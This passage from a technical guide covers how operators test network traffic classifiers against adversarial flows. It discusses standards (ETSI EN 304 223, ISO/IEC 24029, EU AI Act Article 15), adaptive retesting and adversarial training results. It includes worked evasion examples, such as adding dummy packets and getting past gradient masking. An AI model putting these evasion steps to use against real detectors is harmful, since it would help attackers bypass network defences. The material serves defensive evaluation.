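Outside reviewers need enough access to test the robustness claim themselves. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the model and the code, including a single command that classifies an input from start to finish. They mention one review of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. An operator can get much of the same benefit without publication by letting reviewers run the model in the operator's laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers should be free to choose their own attacks,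 because rerunning the operator's tests would only confirm that its program runs.

The operator has good reasons to keep some material out of a public report. Altered flows that still work are ready-made attacks, recordings may reveal what customers do, and exact decision thresholds make further attacks easier. The denominators, perturbation budgets, timeouts and list of untested attackers are much less useful to an attacker, and readers can't interpret the result without them.

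According to Carlini and colleagues, a defence may rely on a secret only if the operator can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker could not extract it through queries. Freshly generated noise can meet both conditions, but a model file, as discussed earlier, is hard to replace. An operator can still keep the file confidential, but the report should not leave out the result for a fully informed attacker on the grounds that nobody outside has the model.

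Carlini and colleagues also treat resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. The blind result in the template helps an operator decide how urgently to act, but it would be misleading as the headline figure in a public report.

### What standards and the EU AI Act require

None of the main European and international texts appears to set a numerical pass mark for a traffic classifier. They mostly require the operator or supplier to choose suitable measures, run tests, and keep records.

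ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025 as EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its 13 principles include evaluating threats, documenting data and models, conducting "appropriate testing and evaluation" and monitoring the system's behaviour. These are high-level requirements for AI systems in general, so they are unlikely to give an operator a maximum attack success rate. A separate specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system conforms.

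ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and counts data poisoning as one type. A supplier that has tested its product only against altered flows should therefore not claim, without qualification, to have tested it against adversarial attacks in ETSI's sense.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes testing in more detail. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025, and ISO's project page listed a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. Operators should check whether ISO has since published it and whether the text has changed.

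The December 2025 draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) comes closest to requiring a pass mark, but lets the assessor choose the number. It requires an organisation to specify its robustness objectives and measures at the start, set thresholds and justify them in writing. The assessor must then compare the results for each part of the system's intended use with the relevant threshold. Where possible, the assessor tests each type of perturbation separately and in meaningful combinations. For the gaming route, this would mean testing delay, padding and injection separately and together, and setting separate thresholds for parts of the network where conditions differ.

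The draft defines stability as producing the same output when the input changes in a specified way, which resembles Jin and Apostolaki's comparison with the original label. A classifier that labels every flow "web browsing" is perfectly stable but almost useless, so a stability figure cannot replace robust accuracy. The series covers only systems that contain neural networks, so an operator with a random forest could follow the same procedure but could not claim that the standard covers its classifier.

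Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once the duties for those systems take effect, it will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Suppliers will have to include accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they will also have to protect against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The Article sets no maximum success rate for such inputs.

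Whether a traffic classifier is high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose. The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can include public communications networks. A classifier that keeps emergency calls working during congestion might qualify, but one that only gives games a faster route probably would not, because its failure does not endanger people or property. Under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which probably excludes a pure intrusion detector. A product that combines security with traffic management is harder to categorize, and its operator should take legal advice.

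Most of the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. An operator that builds a high-risk classifier and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. An operator that buys one has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system, but can become the provider if it substantially modifies the classifier.

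## Testing again after the classifier is changed

An operator that finds a serious weakness will probably harden the classifier and then want to know whether that worked. The quickest check is to replay the adversarial inputs from the first test. If many of them still get the wrong label, the hardening has failed and the operator can stop testing. If they all get the right label, the operator has learned very little, because a real attacker would look for new inputs that fool the hardened classifier.

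The 100-packet download from earlier shows how this happens. With a threshold of 900 bytes, 13 dummy packets lower the mean packet length to about 896, and the classifier labels the download as a game. Suppose the operator adds such flows to the training data with the correct label, and the threshold moves to 895. The replayed attacks now all fail, but a 14th dummy packet lowers the mean to about 889 and the attack works again. An attacker who is allowed 20 dummy packets can lower the mean to 850, so the threshold has to be 850 or lower to stop the attack.

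### Searching again with knowledge of the change

In adaptive testing, the tester attacks the changed classifier from scratch and designs the attack around the change. If the operator has only retrained the model, running PANTS again on the new version may be enough. If the operator has added a component, such as an anomaly detector, the tester has to account for that in the attack too.

A white-box test is not necessarily adaptive. The tester may have all the code and still run a standard attack that the change happens to disable. This often occurs when a defence hides the model's gradients. Suppose the operator keeps the 900-byte threshold but rounds the mean packet length to the nearest 50 bytes before the model reads it. Most small changes now leave the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the test finds no attacks. But 17 dummy packets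 lower the mean to about 869, which rounds to 850, and the model classifies the download as a game again. The attacker needs four more packets than before, which is still within the limit of 20.

A tester who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradients as if the classifier didn't round, or use ZOO with larger steps. The tester can also attack a surrogate that doesn't round and try the resulting flows on the real classifier. If any of these attacks succeeds much more often than the standard one, the standard attack's low success rate came from hidden gradients.

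### Two ways to train on altered traffic

At each step of standard adversarial training, PGD alters the training examples to mislead the current model, and the model then trains on the altered examples. Jin and Apostolaki object that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic and works only for neural networks. PGD also produces feature values that no flow could have, so the model may learn to resist inputs it will never receive.

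Their own procedure starts from a finished model.

1. Train the classifier on ordinary traffic.
2. Use PANTS to generate valid altered flows from the training data.
3. Add these flows to the training set with their original labels, including those that failed to mislead the model.
4. Train the model further on the enlarged set, then attack it again and repeat.

The failed attacks are useful because they usually lie closer to the decision boundary than the original flows. Three rounds were enough in most cases, according to an earlier version of the paper, but two of the transformers needed five.

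Generating several altered versions of each flow can reduce the number of rounds. In the download example, a search that always stops at the smallest successful change would find attacks with 13 packets in the first round, 14 in the second and so on, reaching the limit of 20 in the eighth. If the first round includes flows with every packet count from 13 to 20, one round may be enough.

Jin and Apostolaki compared the two approaches on the application task, with the end-host attacker. Standard adversarial training made the neural networks more robust to both PANTS and Amoeba, but less accurate. The repeated procedure largely preserved accuracy. Altered flows from PGD did not improve robustness, those from Amoeba improved it only against Amoeba, and those from PANTS improved it against both.

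### Retests with three attacks

After hardening, Jin and Apostolaki attacked the models again with PANTS, Amoeba and BAP. They calculated the improvement for each model as

improvement = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before × 100%

The table gives the averages.

| Attack used in the retest | Improvement after hardening with PANTS | Improvement after hardening with Amoeba |
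|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 20.89% |
| Amoeba | 49.98% | 36.89% |
| BAP | 50.52% | 7.50% |
| Mean of the three | 52.72% | 21.76% |

The Amoeba retest was adaptive because Jin and Apostolaki trained a new Amoeba program against each hardened model. They also ran a new PANTS search on each one. They don't say whether they retrained BAP, and if they reused its old patterns, the BAP figures are closer to the results of replaying an old attack.

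Hardening with PANTS worked better than hardening with Amoeba, even against Amoeba's attacks. This is fairly good evidence that the models did not merely learn to recognise patterns specific to PANTS. The 57.65% figure is less convincing on its own, because PANTS generated both the training flows and the test attacks, and could have missed the same weaknesses both times.

The formula measures relative change, so an improvement of 57.65% could mean that the success rate fell from 80% to 34%, or from 10% to 4%. An operator might accept the second result but not the first. The paper's claim that PANTS improves robustness "142% more" than Amoeba is a relative comparison of the two mean improvements, which are already relative (52.72 is 142% more than 21.76). An operator should report the success rates before and after hardening.

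Hardening also adds a lot of training data, which might improve robustness by itself. To check this, Jin and Apostolaki trained models on the same amount of synthetic traffic from NetShare, a program trained to generate traffic resembling recorded packet traces. They used up to 66 times the original number of samples for the random forest and 73 times for the convolutional network. The improvement in robustness was 92% smaller than with PANTS for the random forest and the convolutional network, and 99% smaller for the transformer. The small neural network did not improve.

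This is to be expected, because NetShare is designed to reproduce the original traffic, which an attacker tries to depart from. In the download example, a million realistic copies would leave the same gap in packet length between games and downloads, so the threshold could stay at 900.

### Attackers the training did not cover

Jin and Apostolaki hardened two application classifiers, the small neural network and the convolutional network, against the end-host attacker, whose limits for delay, padding, injection and splitting are (20, 20, 20, 0). They also tested both hardened classifiers against 16 attackers with other limits. The strongest of these, (40, 40, 40, 40), has twice the end-host attacker's limits for delay, padding and injection, and can also split packets. With white-box access, its success rate against the small neural network was 72% lower after hardening than before.

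Only four of the 16 attackers are at least as strong as the training attacker in every respect. These are the white-box and black-box versions of (40, 40, 40, 0) and (40, 40, 40, 40). Most of the others are stronger in some ways and weaker in others. One of the white-box attackers, for example, may delay packets by 39% of the flow's duration but pad only 6% of packets and inject 8.

Jin and Apostolaki think the training makes models rely less on coincidences in the data and more on features that reflect what the traffic really is. If so, it plausibly gives some protection against new attackers. But their result comes from two models on one task, and they do not claim that hardened models resist every attack. The earlier version of the paper mentions at least one case where hardening gave too little protection against an in-path attacker.

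### The effect on ordinary accuracy

The paper says that hardening with PANTS does not reduce accuracy, but its figures don't fully support this. The ranges below cover the four models for each task.

| Task | Accuracy before hardening | Accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| VPN detection | 0.8902–0.9400 | 0.8596–0.9375 |
| Application identification | 0.7666–0.8206 | 0.7400–0.8136 |
| Video resolution | 0.7819–0.8221 | 0.7898–0.8173 |

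The paper doesn't match each figure to a model, but the ranges still set a minimum for the largest loss. Every VPN model was at least 0.8902 accurate before hardening, so the one that ended at 0.8596 lost at least 3.06 percentage points. By the same reasoning, one of the application models lost at least 2.66 points. On test sets of this size, those losses amount to about 52 and 38 more misclassified flows, and some of the second loss could be due to chance. Accuracy on the video task changed very little. Hardening seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases and by about 3 points or more in the worst.

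Losing three points of accuracy can matter a great deal, because the loss affects traffic every day, whether or not anyone attacks. If an operator carries 200,000 gaming sessions in an evening and hardening causes the classifier to miss another 3% of them, 6,000 more sessions take the slow route. If the new errors instead put backups on the fast route, hardening has caused some of the same errors an attacker would try to cause. For an intrusion detector, a three-point loss could mean far more false alarms than the staff can investigate. The operator should therefore compare errors by class before and after hardening, because overall accuracy does not show which classes are mistaken for which.

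The break-even rule from Raff and colleagues gives a rough estimate of when the loss is worthwhile. Under its assumptions, a fall from 0.8902 to 0.8596 is justified if at least 3.4% of flows are adversarial. Hardened models still fail against some attacks, which raises the break-even share. An operator that expects few attacks might do better to cap each customer's use of the fast route and leave the model unchanged.

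### When both sides keep adapting

*NetGuise* retrained both the classifier and the attack in each of four rounds. It first trained the classifier from scratch on the original data plus an equal number of altered flows from the previous attack, with their true labels. It then trained a new attack against that classifier. The table shows how often each attack made the classifier assign the wrong label that the attacker had chosen, on the VPN dataset. The PANTS row is for a version that works without access to the target model.

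| Attack | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS variant | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Retraining helped in every round, but less each time. NetGuise's success rate fell by 19.6 percentage points in the first round and 3.3 in the fourth. If the pattern continued, the rate would level off at around 39%, though four rounds are not much to extrapolate from. BAP's fixed patterns were the easiest for the classifier to learn. An operator that had retested only with BAP or Amoeba would have thought its classifier much safer than it was.

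The experiment probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The attacker could see all 30 packets before altering the first, which *NetGuise* found to be a large advantage. The classifier also trained only on altered flows from the latest round, so it may have lost its resistance to earlier attacks. An operator could keep the flows from every round and include all the earlier attacks in each retest.

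The experiment may also make the defence look better than it is. *NetGuise* warns that a classifier that learns to catch more altered traffic may mislabel more legitimate traffic, but the round-by-round results list only attack success. Without each round's accuracy on unaltered traffic, it is hard to tell whether the gains from later rounds outweighed any loss in that accuracy.

### Giving the classifier more packets or fewer features

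*NetGuise* also tested classifiers that read 50 or 100 packets instead of 30 and, as described earlier, the attack succeeded much less often against them. Macro-F1 on ordinary traffic stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 in all three cases. Reading more packets delays the decision, though. At 50 packets per second, 100 packets take two seconds to arrive, which is tolerable for a long gaming session but makes the classifier useless for a flow that ends sooner.

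However, the attacker in this test did not adapt. An attacker who learned of the change could continue altering packets after the 30th, up to the 100th. The test shows, as expected, that unaltered packets help to identify a flow, but it provides little evidence about how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts. A fair retest would extend the attack to the new window and restart the search.

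Removing features gave a different trade-off. Leaving out packet sizes roughly halved the attack's success but made the classifier much less accurate. A classifier that used only packet directions reduced attack success to 2.7%, but its macro-F1 was 0.42, so it would be of little practical use. Attack success would stay low even if the attacker knew about the change, because in this experiment padding and delay could not alter the sequence of directions. Injecting packets could alter it, so the protection would not extend to Jin and Apostolaki's end-host attacker.

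### Routine retraining and simpler models

Many operators already retrain their models regularly to keep up with changes in traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy call attacks on intrusion detectors impractical in a paper that first appeared in 2023. They report that continuous retraining can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. Their tests used a simple form of it, retraining periodically on recent data.

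Retraining could plausibly defeat attacks prepared against an older model, since each update moves the boundary. But this isn't evidence that the classifier can resist an attacker who searches for a new attack after every update. Retraining on ordinary traffic also won't necessarily move the boundary in a safe direction. In the download example, it could shift the threshold from 900 bytes to 350, which would defeat the old 13-packet attack. It could equally shift the threshold from 350 to 900, which would make the classifier much easier to mislead. Operators therefore have reason to test again after routine retraining, and only weak grounds to expect a better result.

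In May 2026, the same two researchers, elShehaby and Matrawy, proposed avoiding the problem through simpler design in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five and the number of features from 12 to 123. They also compared activation functions, the formulas that determine each unit's output. The most robust design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input.

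At the largest budget, attacks on this model succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training. Models with one hidden layer and 30 features took about eight seconds to train and had an F1 score of 0.995 on ordinary traffic.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the model but did not adapt the attacks, which were all standard gradient-based ones (PGD and two close relatives, FGSM and BIM). The attacks changed feature values directly, so many of the altered inputs may not correspond to real traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking (another name for hidden gradients), because units that output zero also have a slope of zero. They present this as a strength, but it is a reason to doubt the result, because the attacks may have failed only for lack of a useful gradient. Testing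 with ZOO, or with attacks transferred from a similar network with a smoother activation function, would help show whether this happened.

The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. The simple model differed from the other models in depth and number of features as well as in training, and elShehaby and Matrawy did not test a simple model with adversarial training. They also did not test blind changes, which they consider more likely in practice.

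The design advice may still be useful, because a feature that adds nothing to accuracy gives an attacker one more thing to manipulate and can be removed with little loss. But at two of the budgets, attacks succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30, so the smallest model was not always the safest. An operator could include a small model among its candidates and give it the same adaptive test as the others.

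### What should trigger a retest

The operator should decide in advance which changes require a new test, because engineers who have just deployed an update are unlikely to request one. The table lists six such changes.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The decision boundary has moved | Measure clean accuracy, replay old attacks, then search again |
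| New or removed feature | Attackers may control the new feature, and the solver's formulas are out of date | Update the formulas and the threat model, then search again |
| New version of a major application | Its packet sizes and timings may differ from the recordings | Record the new version, repeat the control tests and attack the new flows |
| New protocol | Different packets are visible, and the rules for a valid flow may have changed | Make new recordings and revise the validity rules before any search |
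| New network position | Packets cross different devices before they reach the classifier, with different delays | Reconsider the in-path attackers, then repeat the delay tests |
| Shift in traffic | The test set no longer resembles current traffic | Label a fresh sample and compare accuracy by class |

Someone in the organisation should know when any of the first five happens, but a shift in traffic can go unnoticed. The operator therefore has to monitor for it, for example by tracking the share of flows with each label and the typical values of the main features. These figures can change for harmless reasons, such as a popular game release, and accuracy can fall while they stay the same, so a small hand-labelled sample every month is more reliable. In the Android test described earlier, a random forest did much worse on flows recorded only a month after its training period, so a yearly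 check could come too late.

Some retests can cover only part of the assessment. Measuring clean accuracy and replaying old attacks may take only minutes, and both can run automatically before each release. Searching for new attacks takes longer, but an operator can limit the search to the attacker and traffic classes that caused the most concern last time, and run the complete set on a schedule. In Jin and Apostolaki's published reduced experiments, comparing the hardening methods takes about 9 hours of computing, and testing the additional attackers takes about 11.

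An operator that buys its classifier may not know when the model changes, because vendors can include a new model in a routine software update. The contract should require notice of any change to the model or its features, and the operator should keep the previous version available until the new one has passed the tests.
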